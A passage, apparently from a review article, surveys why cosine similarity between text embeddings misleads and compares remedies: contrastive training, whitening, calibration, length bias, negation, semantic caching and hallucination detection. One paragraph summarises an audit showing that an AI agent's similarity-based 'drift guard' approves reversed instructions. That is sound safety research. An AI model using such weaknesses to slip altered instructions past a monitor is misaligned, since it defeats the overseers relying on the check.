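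Matching pairs normally require labelled data or some way of altering a text without changing its meaning. *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) creates them more simply, using dropout, a common technique in transformer training that randomly sets some of the network's internal values to zero. The encoder processes the same sentence twice with dropout on, and the two slightly different vectors it produces are treated as a matching pair. Gao, Yao and Chen trained BERT this way on a million Wikipedia sentences, in batches of 64.

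They compared ways of making the pairs on the development set of the STS benchmark:

| How the matching pair differs | Correlation with human ratings |
| --- | --- |
| Different dropout, 10% of values | 0.825 |
| One copy loses 10% of its length | 0.778 |
| One word replaced by a synonym | 0.774 |
| One word deleted | 0.759 |
| No dropout | 0.711 |
| Same dropout in both copies | 0.436 |

In the last two rows, the two vectors are identical, so the model learns nothing from matching them and only pushes different sentences apart. The method needs the small random difference between the two vectors. Cruder edits probably do worse because they often change the sentence's meaning.

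Gao, Yao and Chen train on labelled sentence pairs, treating two sentences as a match when one follows from the other. Adding a contradictory sentence as a hard negative raised the correlation from 0.849 to 0.862. These negatives train the model to treat some sentences on the same topic as poor matches.

### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, explain what the contrastive loss rewards by splitting it into two goals. Alignment means that matching texts have nearby vectors, and uniformity means that all vectors spread evenly over the sphere. For vectors of length 1, common measures of the two are

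alignment = average of ‖x − x⁺‖² over matching pairs

uniformity = log of the average of exp(−2‖x − y‖²) over random pairs

Lower is better for both. Wang and Isola proved that, as the number of negatives M grows, the contrastive loss minus log M approaches

−(1/τ) × average cos(x, x⁺) + average over x of log(average over y of exp(cos(x, y)/τ))

Perfect alignment minimises the first term, and a perfectly even spread minimises the second if the encoder can produce one. The two goals can conflict on a finite set of texts. The theorem describes the optimum, which training may not reach.

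Contrastive training also reduces a shared mean through the second term. Gao, Yao and Chen show that the average log in this term is at least the average cosine divided by τ. The average cosine between vectors of length 1 equals the squared length of their mean, so the second term can't become small while the mean is long. They also argue that the loss reduces the largest share of variation in any direction, but their proof assumes that all cosines are positive, so it no longer applies once training has spread the vectors out.

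Unlike the average cosine, the uniformity measure also detects a dominant direction. Vectors split equally between (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have an average cosine of 0, as do vectors split equally among (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Their uniformity scores are −0.69 and −1.35 respectively, because the exponential penalises close pairs more than it rewards distant ones. Contrastive training can therefore reduce dominant directions as well as a shared mean.

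### How the repairs compared on similarity ratings

Gao, Yao and Chen evaluated the main methods in the same way on seven sets of human similarity ratings, because earlier papers had combined the results differently. Their average correlations are now of historical interest, since current models are much better trained to begin with.

| Starting point | No repair | BERT-flow | Whitening | SimCSE |
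| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, no labelled data | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| RoBERTa, no labelled data | 0.57 | not reported | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| BERT with labelled sentence pairs | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

In the last row, the first three columns start from Sentence-BERT, while SimCSE trains BERT directly on labelled pairs. BERT-flow and whitening each added about 0.10 to raw BERT's score but only 0.02 to Sentence-BERT's. SimCSE's gain over raw BERT was nearly twice as large as theirs. Whitening did as well as BERT-flow with much less work.

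Alignment explains the difference. In Gao, Yao and Chen's measurements, raw BERT had good alignment but poor uniformity. Flow and whitening greatly improved uniformity but worsened alignment, because they pushed matching texts apart along with unrelated ones. SimCSE improved uniformity while keeping alignment steady.

This is the main reason contrastive training became the standard remedy. It can also use pairs of questions and passages, which no adjustment based on variance can do, and it needs no extra transformation at query time. But the kind of similarity a model learns depends on the training pairs. SimCSE without labels trains the model to match a sentence with itself, which is much closer to similarity in meaning than to relevance.

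### Tests on current embedding models

Centring might still help if embeddings share a mean after contrastive training. Ren and colleagues tested this on 38 embedding models with more than 600 tasks from MMTEB, a multilingual successor to the MTEB benchmark. They estimated the mean from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences and removed its direction from the embeddings. Classification clearly improved for 29 models and clearly worsened for none. Retrieval improved for 22 and worsened for 4, but five models in the Snowflake family accounted for about four-fifths of the total retrieval effect.

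The repair tended to help classification more for models with a longer mean vector (correlation 0.72). After noticing this pattern, Ren and colleagues deliberately added more such models, so the counts overstate how often the repair would help a randomly chosen model.

They also compared stronger repairs on five models. In the table below, the baselines are the squared lengths of the means, and the other columns show changes in average score in percentage points.

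| Model | Baseline | Subtract the mean | Remove the mean's direction | Subtract the mean and remove the top direction | Whitening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E5-large-instruct | 0.72 | +0.59 | +0.62 | +0.56 | −5.18 |
| Snowflake-m | 0.58 | +0.40 | +0.69 | +0.87 | −0.64 |
| BGE-base | 0.35 | +0.22 | +0.23 | +0.26 | −1.79 |
| Nomic-v1 | 0.35 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.70 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.04 | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.64 |

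Whitening lowered the average for every model, especially the one with the highest baseline. The milder repairs changed it by less than one point. Ren and colleagues find it notable that removing the mean's direction and removing the top direction give such similar results, although the two directions are nearly at right angles in three of the models. The results are similar because the method that removes the top direction subtracts the mean first, so both methods remove the shared part.

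These gains are limited evidence that the repairs improve cosine. After each repair in the table, Ren and colleagues rescaled the vectors to length 1. When they subtracted the mean from E5-large-instruct's vectors without rescaling, the gain was 0.07 points instead of 0.59. Rescaling can't change a cosine, so the other 0.52 points must come from tasks that use the vectors in another way, such as training a classifier on them.

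Whitening had already done badly in an earlier study of classification. Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, averaged five versions of whitening on eight encoders and seven datasets. Accuracy fell in 55 of the 56 combinations. Average accuracy for five of the encoders was:

| Encoder | Coordinates | Before whitening | After whitening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
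| BERT | 768 | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| Sentence-BERT | 768 | 81.7% | 77.6% |
| OpenAI's small embedding model | 1,536 | 84.5% | 77.3% |
| LLaMA | 4,096 | 81.5% | 66.2% |
| AnglE-LLaMA (fine-tuned) | 4,096 | 84.3% | 70.5% |

On similarity ratings, whitening helped raw BERT and LLaMA but generally not the fine-tuned encoders. It raised the [IsoScore] of every kind of encoder, to nearly 1 for LLaMA 2, so a more even spread doesn't guarantee better results. *Just Rank* (2022) also found that BERT-flow, whitening and the removal of top directions improved similarity scores a lot, while results on other tasks stayed about the same or fell.

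Whitening still seems useful for retrieval with raw language models. *Generative Giants, Retrieval Weaklings* (2025) used a similar adjustment on models that process both text and images, and consistently improved retrieval without further training. *Isotropic Representation Can Improve Dense Retrieval* (2022) applied flows and whitening to BERT-based search. As with similarity ratings, a simple repair can help more when the encoder's training has done less to prepare it for comparing texts.

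### Samples, stored vectors and noise

Whether a repair works can depend on the sample of sentences used to fit it. Li and colleagues measured how well the cosine similarity of BERT embeddings correlated with ratings on the STS benchmark. The correlation was 0.590 before repair, 0.586 after they trained the flow on sentences from other datasets, and 0.707 after they trained it on the benchmark's own sentences, including the test sentences but not their ratings. A search engine can fit a repair to a sample of its own documents, but not to queries it hasn't received yet.

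A general sample may also miss what the documents in a specialised collection share. The mean of MiniLM-L6's embeddings of Wikipedia sentences has a length of 0.19. Ceccherini and colleagues' invoices had an average pairwise cosine of 0.28 under the same encoder, which implies a mean of length 0.53. Subtracting the Wikipedia mean would therefore leave most of the invoices' shared component. Wu and colleagues' EmbedFilter avoids this problem because it needs no sample.

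Any repair must apply to both queries and stored documents. Linear repairs can use the stored vectors without running the encoder again, but 10 million vectors of 768 coordinates still take up about 31 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Rewriting them also means rebuilding the search index and choosing new thresholds, and all of this must be repeated if the sample statistics change. Training the encoder further takes even more computation, because every document then needs a new embedding. *DEPT* (2026), a retrieval method for language models, avoids this by penalising changes to document embeddings during training, so that the cached vectors and a fixed whitening transformation remain usable.

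Liang, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Linking Unstructured Data for Multi-step Reasoning*, tested repairs in a database that stores only pairs of texts below a distance threshold. They built a new index and set a new threshold for each repair, then measured what share of the 20 best results fell below the threshold. After removing the top direction, the share was 99% on film data and 97% on molecular data. It was 91% and 87% after whitening, and 92% and 87% with unrepaired vectors and a threshold set by the same rule. Each method's own distances determined its 20 best results, so the test measures how reliably the index works, not whether the results were relevant.

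Another problem with whitening is that it amplifies directions in which the vectors barely vary. It divides each direction by its standard deviation, so it multiplies a direction with variance 0.0001 by 100 and leaves one with variance 1 unchanged. If the small variations are noise, they count as much in the cosine as real differences in meaning. A linear classifier could in principle undo the rescaling, but with limited training data it can fit the amplified noise.

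Small samples make this worse. Forooghi and colleagues' customer-review dataset has 3,777 texts, so a covariance matrix estimated from it would show no variance in at least 320 of LLaMA's 4,096 dimensions. Whitening lowered LLaMA's accuracy on that dataset from 90% to 61%. Sample size can't fully explain the harm, though, because whitening also harmed E5-large-instruct when the statistics came from 100,000 sentences.

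Software can limit the damage by keeping only the directions with the most variance, or by adding a small constant to every variance before dividing. *DEPT* combines such a constant with an adjustable whitening strength between 0 and 1. Whitening at half strength can mean dividing each direction by the square root of its standard deviation. In the example with four vectors, this gives A and B a cosine of 0.5, compared with 0.8 for centring alone and 0 for full whitening. The best strength depends on how much of the variance reflects meaning, so choosing it requires examples of texts that should match.

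## The second view: cosine orders pairs well but its values cannot be read

According to the second view, the encoder puts pairs in the right order, but users misread the scale. The repairs in the previous section treat a high cosine between unrelated texts as a defect in the vectors. On this view, the vectors are no more defective than a Fahrenheit thermometer that reads 68 in a room at 20 degrees Celsius.

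Developers of encoders with very high baselines defend them this way. In *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user reports that E5 gave "armadillo" and "read" a cosine of 0.79, and gave the random letters "ajkshdk" and the word "here" 0.82. E5's developer replied that only the order of the scores matters, and that a model is good as long as relevant pairs score even slightly higher than irrelevant ones. Users of GTE got a similar answer in *Cosine Similarity is always HIGH*.

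### How a low temperature narrows the scores

Cosine scores are saturated when they fall in a narrow high band, so that pairs with different meanings get nearly the same score. According to E5's documentation on Hugging Face, *e5 large*, the model's scores usually range from about 0.7 to 1.0 because its contrastive training used a low temperature of 0.01.

The contrastive loss divides every cosine by the temperature τ, so it measures the gaps between cosines in units of τ. Suppose a text's match competes with 1,000 other texts, all with cosines 0.15 lower. At τ = 0.01, the gap is 15 units, and the softmax gives the match a probability of

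1 / (1 + 1000 e^(−15)) = 0.9997

The loss can hardly fall further, so training barely pushes the other texts further away. At τ = 0.05, the same gap is only 3 units and the match's probability is 0.02. For the probability to reach 0.9997, the gap would have to widen to 0.75.

*Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) shows that as the temperature τ approaches 0, the match only has to score higher than the nearest negative, by any margin.

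The narrow band may be a side effect of training with a low temperature. In *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, another Hugging Face thread, E5's developer explains that the sentence-transformers models use a temperature of 0.05 by default, and that lowering it improved ranking in preliminary experiments. But *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* warns that an extremely small temperature makes training concentrate on one or two negatives and badly harms the results.

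Temperature explains the width of the band better than its height, because the loss depends only on the differences between cosines. The height probably comes from the encoder, whose cosines are often close to 1 before contrastive training. At a low temperature, training can finish after separating them only slightly.

### Where the cosine function is flat

"Saturation" can also refer to the shape of the cosine function, which is nearly flat near 0° and 180°. Widening an angle from 10° to 20° lowers the cosine by 0.045, but widening it from 80° to 90° lowers it by 0.174. Vectors in a narrow cone therefore get even more similar scores than their angles suggest. Software could report the angle instead, but the order of the pairs would stay the same.

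Li and Li (2023), in *Angle-Optimized Text Embeddings*, argue that the flat zones of the cosine curve also harm training, because a small slope produces a small gradient. They note that many datasets label pairs only as 1 (similar) or 0 (dissimilar), and say both labels fall in these zones. That is true of a cosine of 1, but a cosine of 0 corresponds to 90°, where the curve is steepest.

Their method, AnglE, adds a training objective based on angles. It treats the two halves of each vector as the real and imaginary parts of complex numbers, then divides one text's numbers by the other's to compare their angles. Removing this objective lowered the correlation with human ratings on the STS benchmark from 0.863 to 0.853. But training on the angle objective alone gave 0.852, compared with 0.853 for a cosine objective alone. If flatness were a serious obstacle, the angle objective should have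 done clearly better than the cosine objective.

Draganov, Vadgama and Bekkers (2024), in *The Hidden Pitfalls of the Cosine Similarity Loss*, derive the size of the gradient for a vector z at an angle φ to its match:

sin φ / ‖z‖

Both a flat part of the curve and a long vector therefore slow training. In a simulation, long vectors slowed it about 100-fold, and wide angles only about twofold. When image models were trained, between 2% and 28% of matching pairs were more than 90° apart in the first pass through the data, but at most 1% were by the sixteenth. The paper concludes that wide angles hardly matter in practice. Vector length does matter, and it grows during training because the gradient is at right angles to the vector, so by Pythagoras' theorem every step lengthens it. Dividing the network's initial weights by a constant such as 3 or 9 made training faster.

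The flat parts of the cosine function therefore explain at most a small part of why scores saturate. Temperature and the raw encoder's crowded vectors are more likely causes.

### One threshold, six encoders

Tacheny provides the most direct evidence that cosine can order pairs correctly even when its values don't match human ratings. Tacheny tested six embedding models on 1,379 sentence pairs from the STS benchmark, with the human ratings rescaled from 0–5 to 0–1. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher. In the table, precision is the share of accepted pairs that people rated at 0.8 or higher.

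| Encoder | Spearman correlation with ratings | Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 | Precision at a threshold of 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.819 | 26.9% | 63.9% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| paraphrase-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.861 | 26.1% | 67.2% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% |

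The encoders order the pairs about equally well, but a cosine threshold of 0.8 is strict for all-mpnet-base-v2 and nearly useless for gte-base. With gte-base, the threshold gives a precision of only 29.0%, compared with 24.5% for accepting every pair.

The average human rating of pairs with a cosine near 0.8 was 0.763 under one encoder and 0.189 under another. Three encoders had averages of about 0.70 to 0.76, bge-base had 0.63, and e5-base and gte-base had about 0.2. Although e5-base orders the pairs best, its values are among the furthest from the human ratings. The closest values come from all-mpnet-base-v2, which orders the pairs worst. An even spread of scores is therefore not a reliable sign of a good encoder.

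### Turning a cosine into a human rating

Tacheny's remedy is calibration, which leaves the vectors alone and changes only the reported number. For each encoder, an S-shaped function called a sigmoid turns the cosine s into an estimated human rating:

g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(as + b)))

The slope a sets how much the function stretches the encoder's band of scores, and a cosine of −b/a maps to 0.5. Fitting a and b minimises the squared differences between g(s) and the human ratings of 5,749 training pairs.

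The two encoders and the Tacoma Narrows passages from the first section provide a small example. Suppose people's ratings average 0.18 for pairs to which the first encoder gives a cosine of 0.86, and 0.88 for pairs to which it gives a cosine of 0.93.

1. The inverse of the sigmoid is ln(g / (1 − g)). It turns the ratings 0.18 and 0.88 into −1.5 and 2.0.
2. The slope is the rise over the run: a = 3.5 / 0.07 = 50.
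3. The offset follows from either point: b = 2.0 − 50 × 0.93 = −44.5.

Suppose the same procedure gives a = 7 and b = −3.1 for the second encoder.

| Passage | First encoder: cosine | First encoder: calibrated | Second encoder: cosine | Second encoder: calibrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Same question, reworded | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| C. Month and year of the collapse | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
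| D. Full date of the collapse | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| B. Length of the main span | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

With a threshold of 0.8 on the raw cosine, all four passages passed for the first encoder and none passed for the second. With the threshold on the calibrated score, only A passes for either encoder. That threshold is equivalent to a raw cosine of 0.918 for the first encoder and 0.641 for the second. Accepting only A is right for a program that looks for duplicate questions, but someone who wants the date still has to go to the third-ranked passage to find it.

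In Tacheny's tests on new pairs, a calibrated threshold of 0.8 had a precision of 80.3% to 85.0%, whichever encoder produced the scores. The improvement comes from a stricter cut-off for encoders such as e5-base. Raising the raw threshold would achieve the same for a single encoder, but calibration gives a number that keeps roughly the same meaning when the encoder changes. A stricter cut-off also misses more of the pairs that people consider similar, whereas the raw threshold missed almost none of them under e5-base.

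The average difference between two encoders' scores for the same pair fell from 0.181 to 0.073. It didn't fall to zero because the encoders sometimes disagreed about which of two pairs was more similar. This happened in 8.0% to 14.8% of comparisons, depending on the two encoders.

The choice of function mattered little. Tacheny also tried beta calibration, which has three parameters, and isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing step function. Their results differed from the sigmoid's mainly at the top of the scale. The sigmoid can't reach 1 even for identical texts, and a threshold of 0.9 on its scores would have accepted none of the test pairs.

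### Calibrated scores on other datasets

The calibrated values did not transfer well to SICK-R and STR-2022, two other collections of rated sentence pairs. The table shows the average difference between the encoders' scores and the human ratings, before and after applying the sigmoid from the STS benchmark. Tacheny computes this difference by sorting pairs into ten groups by score and comparing each group's average score with its average rating.

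| Encoder | STS benchmark | SICK-R | STR-2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.042 → 0.039 | 0.041 → 0.111 | 0.046 → 0.140 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.084 → 0.025 | 0.051 → 0.088 | 0.046 → 0.137 |
| paraphrase-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.087 → 0.018 | 0.056 → 0.086 | 0.031 → 0.125 |
| bge-base | 0.220 → 0.025 | 0.117 → 0.096 | 0.159 → 0.115 |
| e5-base | 0.354 → 0.016 | 0.252 → 0.099 | 0.340 → 0.140 |
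| gte-base | 0.359 → 0.021 | 0.262 → 0.072 | 0.357 → 0.083 |

On the two new datasets, calibration made the scores of three of the six encoders less accurate than the raw cosine. The calibrated scores were too low for all six. Tacheny suspects the rating instructions are the cause, since raters judged similarity for the STS benchmark but relatedness, which is looser, for the other two. The datasets also contain different sentences, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. Calibration still brought the encoders' scores much closer together, reducing their average difference on SICK-R from 0.169 to 0.074.

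The meaning of a calibrated score therefore depends on the judgements used to calibrate it. Tacheny notes that the score estimates the similarity rating people would give a pair, not the probability that a stored answer is correct.

### Survey answers within a tenth of a point

*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026) uses an embedding model to convert a language model's free-text survey answers to ratings from 1 to 5. The embedding model compares each answer with five reference statements, one per rating. The highest and lowest of the five cosines typically differ by only 0.05 to 0.10, so the conversion has to rely on small differences between scores.

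One simulated answer began "Maybe. It depends on whether they have what I need", which should count as a 3. Its cosines with the five statements ran from 0.812 to 0.895. If we apply a softmax directly to these cosines, the most likely rating is only e^0.083 ≈ 1.09 times as probable as the least likely one.

Vera Pichardo first stretches the scores so that they run from 0 to 1:

ŝ = (s − smallest) / (largest − smallest)

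The statement for a rating of 3 then scores 1 and the runner-up scores 0.31. After a softmax with a temperature of 0.2, the right rating is about 30 times as likely as the runner-up. Dividing the raw cosines by 0.2 × 0.083 = 0.017 would give the same probabilities, so the stretching is equivalent to using a separate temperature for each answer.

The method fits the second view because it turns a narrow band of cosines into a clear choice without changing their order. However, the closest statement always gets a 1, even if the answer resembles none of the five. On 69 test answers, the method chose the expected rating 65% to 67% of the time and came within one point 91% of the time. Embedding answers as queries and statements as documents widened the typical span of cosines from about 0.05 to 0.15, which shows that the encoder's input format also affects the scale.

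### Caches and thresholds for each entry

A semantic cache reuses a language model's stored answers for similar questions. If the similarity threshold is too low, users get the answer to a different question. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) reports that a low fixed threshold led to wrong answers on 11% to 34% of requests in its benchmarks. The true rates are lower, because a human check found errors in the benchmarks' labels at high similarity.

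Even a well-chosen threshold for each encoder may not work for every question. Suppose a cache contains "Who won the World Cup in 2018?" and "How do I reset my password?" A question about the 2022 World Cup might have a cosine of 0.95 with the first but need a different answer. "I can't log in, how do I get a new password?" might have a cosine of only 0.80 with the second but need the same answer. Any threshold low enough to accept the password question also accepts the World Cup question.

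vCache, a caching system that Tacheny contrasts with calibration, learns a separate threshold for each stored entry. *Many Steps into One* (2026) describes a re-implementation. Each entry starts without observations, so the cache sends similar questions to the language model and records whether the new answer agrees with the stored one. It then fits a sigmoid that estimates the probability of agreement from the cosine. Because a few observations leave this estimate uncertain, the cache uses a cautious upper bound on the threshold.

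The cache reused few answers in this test because its bound was cautious. Removing the bound raised the share of reused answers to about 85%, but accuracy fell below that of the language model, and 100 to 536 answers per 10,000 queries were out of date. The test used the small encoder MiniLM, whereas vCache's developers used larger ones, so their system may reuse more answers than it did here.

vCache's error limit also covers only disagreement with the language model. In the re-implementation, 62% to 92% of reused answers were wrong when checked against the correct ones, about as often as the model's own answers. The cache can keep its promise and still repeat the model's mistakes.

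Setting a separate threshold for each entry goes beyond the second view. It still relies on cosine to order the questions that compete for one stored answer, but it allows a cosine of 0.9 from the same encoder to mean different things for different entries. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* also tested how much a cache could improve if a perfect judge checked each candidate before reuse. At the same error rate, the share of requests the cache could serve with stored answers rose by 20 to 28 percentage points. A cosine threshold therefore rejects many answers that would have been correct.

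A threshold fitted to each model has a similar limit in code search. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (Talukder, Alam and Azim, 2026) set a separate threshold for each of eight encoders, without labelled pairs, to find functions that could move from one hardware device to another. Of the 4,815 pairs above the thresholds, only 128 passed further checks for hardware compatibility. A function that reads an analogue signal and one that drives a light and a buzzer had a similarity of 0.960, so no threshold could have rejected this pair and still accepted the compatible pairs that scored lower.

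### Longer texts score higher

Text length is the hardest problem for a single map per encoder. The company Jina AI measured the cosines that its embedding model jina-embeddings-v3 gives to texts from CISI, a collection of 1,460 documents for testing search systems.

| Texts compared | Average cosine | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two sentences | 0.254 | 0.116 |
| A sentence and a document | 0.276 | 0.119 |
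| Two documents | 0.343 | 0.116 |
| Two bundles of ten documents | 0.658 | 0.09 |

The sentences average 27.5 words and the documents 119. Most of these pairs have no particular connection beyond coming from the same collection. A threshold of 0.5 rejects most pairs of documents but accepts nearly all pairs of bundles.

No increasing function of the cosine can fix this. A cosine of 0.60 between two sentences is three standard deviations above the average for sentences, so the two are very probably related. But it is lower than 0.658, the cosine of two typical bundles, and any increasing function keeps it lower. This problem doesn't affect Tacheny's calibration because only 15 of the 2,758 texts in its main test had more than one sentence.

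Averaging can produce this kind of bias. Suppose any two texts in a collection have a cosine of b. If we average the length-1 vectors of n texts, and separately average those of n others, the cosine between the two averages is

nb / (1 + (n − 1)b)

For b = 0.343 and n = 10, the formula gives 0.84. The measured value of 0.658 is lower, perhaps because a transformer that processes ten documents together doesn't simply average their vectors. Without a shared component, b = 0 and the averages have a cosine of 0, however long the texts are.

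If a long text just repeats a short one, the average stays the same and so does the cosine. Jina AI likewise expects no bias from repetition, and attributes the effect to long texts covering more things. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) makes the same argument in more detail, arguing that pooling varied content causes the effect that others attribute to length. To separate length from variety, it compares texts that repeat one sentence up to ten times with texts that join random sentences.

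Researchers who study "length collapse" attribute the problem to attention instead. Attention smooths out differences between the tokens' vectors by mixing them. The researchers prove that this smoothing gets stronger in longer texts, until the tokens retain little more than what they have in common. To counter it, they add a temperature to the softmax in the attention layers, which requires no further training.

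Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, measured the effect on 20,000 Reddit comments by cutting each one to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. As the comments grew from 10 to 150 words, their average cosine rose from 0.904 to 0.968 under raw DeBERTa and from 0.452 to 0.612 under BGE, a fine-tuned encoder. Under all-mpnet-base-v2, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend, so the bias is not inevitable. The longer versions have the same authors and topics as the shorter ones but say more, so the rise under the other two models fits both explanations.

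Some encoders may resist it partly because of the texts they were trained on. *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that how evenly contrastive training spreads vectors depends heavily on the range of text lengths in the training data.

Differences in text length can create a false trend in similarity. In an earlier study, Liu found that the similarity of conservative users' comments on a Reddit forum rose after December 2022, by 0.0081 relative to its previous trend, while that of liberal users' comments on a similar forum changed far less. But the conservative users' comments had been getting shorter, from 109 words on average in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, and 81% of the difference between the two groups remained. When they compared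 only comments of similar length, they found no significant difference under any of the three encoders.

Subtracting the mean vector, the simplest geometric fix, does not solve the problem. After Liu and Shu centred and rescaled DeBERTa's vectors, the average cosine was 0.337 for comments of 10 words, 0.026 for 40 words and 0.321 for 150 words. Very short and very long comments seem to occupy separate regions, both away from the overall mean.

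Software could instead calibrate cosine separately for each text length by subtracting the average cosine for texts of that length and dividing by the standard deviation. In Jina AI's data, the two sentences with a cosine of 0.60 would then score 3.0, and the two typical bundles would score 0. Jina AI doubts that a correction fitted to one dataset would work on another. The correction also changes the order of pairs, so anyone who uses it accepts that cosine orders texts of different lengths incorrectly.

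The bias may be smaller in ordinary search, which compares a short question with passages of moderate length. In Jina AI's data, a sentence's average cosine was only 0.022 higher with documents than with other sentences. Encoding one text as a query and the other as a passage lowered the averages to 0.124 for sentences and 0.200 for documents, but narrowed the gap between them only from 0.089 to 0.076. A duplicate filter that compares long documents with each other, and short ones with each other, needs a different threshold for each length.

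## The third view: similarity is the wrong quantity for relevance and sufficiency

According to the third view, cosine similarity would mislead even if an encoder spread its vectors evenly and its scores matched human ratings of similarity exactly. A text can closely resemble another and still contradict it, get a fact wrong or leave a question unanswered. The evidence comes from real encoders, which measure similarity imperfectly, so each failure could occur because similarity is the wrong quantity or only because the encoder measured it badly.

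### Opposite statements get high scores

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from US federal regulations, using the multilingual sentence encoder SONAR. The original sentence says that additional funding for Fulbright scholars "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gives 0.98, so the negation scores higher than the harmless rewording. Calibration can't fix this because it preserves the order of the scores.

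Psychological questionnaires contain many such opposites. For example, "I am the life of the party" and "I don't talk a lot" both measure extraversion, but people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. In *semanticfa*, Yanitski and Westbury (2026) embedded the 50 statements of a personality questionnaire with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Opposed statements about the same trait had a similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.57 for statements about different traits. They also cite an earlier result from another encoder, in which "I am the life of the party" had a cosine of 0.35 with its opposite, "I keep in the background", and 0.32 with the compatible "I make friends easily".

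One proposed fix multiplies the vectors of reverse-worded statements by −1. Yanitski and Westbury explain that this also reverses everything the statement has in common with other sentences. In the earlier example, where each vector has a shared part of length 3 and an individual part of length 1, flipping one vector changes its cosine with an unrelated text from 0.90 to −0.90. The flipped vector points in nearly the opposite direction from the vectors of practically all other texts. In their test, flipping did not improve agreement with the raw answers of 874,434 people.

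*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audits a "drift guard", a check in an AI agent system that is meant to detect when a rewritten instruction no longer means the same as the original. The guard raises an alarm when the cosine between the two versions falls below 0.60. It raised no alarm for any of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that scored 0.96 after changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness. It also approved all 15 faithful rewrites. The altered instructions scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, probably because they shared wording with the originals. The faithful ones scored between 0.869 and 0.993, so moving the threshold would hardly help.

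People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but they replace most of the words when they restate it. Frias measured word overlap as the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The typical reversal had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and the typical full restatement had 0.06. To separate wording from meaning, Frias wrote four variants of each original, which kept or reversed its meaning in similar or different words.

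In 13 of 18 tests, every reversal in similar words scored higher than every faithful restatement in different words. But when reversals and faithful versions had the same high word overlap, the two best encoders gave the faithful version the higher cosine in 79% to 90% of comparisons. For these encoders, reversing the meaning does tend to lower the cosine, but wording affects it more. The percentages are rough because each came from ten pairs of each kind.

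Encoders that match text with images or sounds show a similar pattern. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" to a concept's name shifts an image-text encoder's vector in a fairly consistent direction, with an average cosine of 0.62 between the shifts for different concepts. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found that in one audio-text model, negating a sound in a query had only 12% of the effect of replacing it with another sound. Both models encode negation, but it makes up a small part of the vector.

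Training can increase the effect of contradiction and negation on similarity. Yanitski and Westbury describe an encoder that other researchers retrained on about 570,000 labelled sentence pairs, with negative target similarities for contradictions. It still predicted positive correlations for 67% of pairs of survey items, compared with 59% in people's answers. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025), encoders that produce one vector per text did poorly on every type of negation, except for Sentence-T5, which was trained for similarity in meaning.

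That exception makes negation a weaker argument for the third view. A good measure of similarity in meaning should score a contradiction lower than a paraphrase, so the failures mostly show that encoders measure similarity badly. In a search engine, a high score for both a statement and its negation may even be right. Someone who asks whether a drug is safe in pregnancy needs to see both a passage that says it is and one that says it isn't. The failure matters most when a program treats a high cosine as a sign that two texts agree.

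### Invented answers stay close to their sources

Chatbots that retrieve documents before they answer sometimes add claims that the documents don't support. One way to detect this is to compare the answer with the documents, on the assumption that an invented answer will be less similar to them. Sinha (2025) tested this assumption in *The Semantic Illusion*.

The basic score is 1 minus the highest cosine between the answer and any of its source documents. Sinha averages it with two others. One comes from an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, and the other counts words in the answer that resemble nothing in the sources. A higher average should mean that the answer is more likely to be invented. Sinha then sets the threshold by conformal prediction:

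1. Compute the scores of n answers known to be invented.
2. Sort them from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the share of invented answers that the detector may miss, α, and use the score in position (n + 1)α, rounded up, as the threshold.
4. Flag every new answer that scores at or above the threshold.

With 99 invented answers and α = 0.05, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. If a new invented answer comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 5% chance of falling below the threshold, whatever the scores measure.

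The method controls the share of invented answers the detector catches, but not the false positive rate, which is the share of faithful answers it wrongly flags. A detector that flagged 95% of all answers at random would catch 95% of the invented ones with a false positive rate of 95%, so a useful score must have a much lower false positive rate while catching as many invented answers.

| Dataset | Source of the invented answers | Invented answers caught | False positive rate |
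| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | answers swapped between questions | 96% | 0% |
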